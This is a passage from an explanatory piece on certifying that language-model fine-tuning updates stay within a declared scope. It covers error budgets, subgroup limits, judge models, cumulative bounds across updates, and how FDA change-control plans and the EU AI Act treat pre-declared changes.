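These guarantees depend on two conditions. If a developer tests four versions and releases the best, each one has to pass at an error rate of 1.25% instead of 5%, or one may pass by luck. The test requests must also resemble future traffic. If some kinds of out-of-scope request become up to three times as common after release, the share of all requests that are out of scope and get a changed response could be up to three times the certified figure.

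### Sensitive groups

An average over all traffic can hide a small group in which almost everything changed. For example, with the fact-editing update trained with an out-of-scope penalty but no true facts, Qwen's average leakage was 5.3%, yet about 90% of its near-scope answers changed. Leakage on everything else was about 2%.

Groups in which a change would do real harm therefore need their own limits. For the retailer's assistant, these might be complaints, questions about allergies and messages from customers with disabilities. Someone has to name the groups before training, for the same reason that the scope has to be set first. The total error rate also has to be divided among the groups. If it is 5% and there are five groups, each gets 1%, and certifying a limit of 2% takes at least 228 decisions per group, all unchanged. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need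 about 22,800 requests to include that many, so it is better to sample from the group directly.

Asking a language model which requests are related to the rule is a poor way to predict where an update will act, and so where to test most thoroughly. When Usama and Qadir used Qwen2.5-7B as such a judge, its predictions of which out-of-scope decisions would change were little better than guessing. For the medical and legal updates, adding the judge's output to the original model's margin made the prediction worse, lowering the scores from 0.86–0.91 to 0.79–0.82.

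Forecasts from short pilot versions of the updates worked better, except for the fact edits on Llama, where the forecast scored 0.55. Forecasts can help identify groups to add to the list, but a sample chosen by forecast isn't random, so it can't be the basis for a certificate.

A judge can still help sort requests by scope, as long as the developer knows which way it errs. If it labels too few requests as in scope, the result is too pessimistic because some intended changes count as leakage. Labelling too many as in scope is worse, because real leakage goes uncounted. If the judge wrongly places up to 1% of all traffic in scope, the developer has to add that 1% to the certified share of traffic that changed out of scope. People can estimate this error by labelling a sample of requests as in or out of scope, which is usually easier than judging whether each answer is correct.

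### Several updates in a row

A company that adds a new rule every month could pass every test and still end up with a very different model. For each update t, let dₜ be the share of all traffic that is outside that update's scope and changed anyway. After T updates,

share of traffic that changed and was in none of the scopes ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

If the final model decides a request differently from the first model, at least one update between them must have changed that decision. If the request was outside every update's scope, that change counted as leakage when it happened.

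The bound grows in proportion to the number of updates. Ten updates at 2% each allow a change of up to 20%, and after 20 updates at 5% each the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. It is exact only when every update changes different requests, but in practice updates often change the same close decisions. After four updates with the penalty, the bound was 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama, about three times the share of decisions that had changed. Comparing the last model directly with the first gave much tighter certificates of 5.2% and 6.8%. A company should therefore keep its original model and repeat that comparison from time to time.

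The chance of error also grows with each test. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, at least one mistake is likely. One solution gives test number t an error rate of 6/(π²t²) times the total allowed. With a total of 5%, the first test gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. Each test also needs fresh traffic if earlier results on the same requests influenced which model the company released.

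### Changes that regulators accept in advance

Two regulators let a company describe future changes to an AI system once, instead of asking for approval each time. One provision covers medical devices and the other covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so neither is likely to apply to an assistant that drafts emails. But Usama and Qadir point out that both provisions rely on an update changing only what the company declared, and they knew of no existing method that could show this for a language model.

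The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a "predetermined change control plan" as part of an application to market a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the company can make those modifications without a new application for each. Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, the part on method should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance isn't binding, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. A leakage test would fit under performance evaluation, with the description of modifications as the declared scope.

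The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online text of the act, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". An exception applies to systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the same text, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. It describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so it is doubtful whether the exception covers a developer who fine-tunes a new rule by hand.

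The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives an example of how unclear the line is. A company uses the latest twelve months of applications to retrain a system that ranks job applicants. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a substantial modification. When the report appeared in June, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the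 first assessment. A broad definition leaves more room for later changes, much as a broad scope makes low leakage easier to achieve.

Another of its examples involves a hospital with several connected AI systems. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. A second system uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. Nobody has changed the second system, but its warnings may become less reliable because the risk scores it receives now mean something different. A leakage test of the first system alone would not detect this, since the changed scores were within that system's declared scope.
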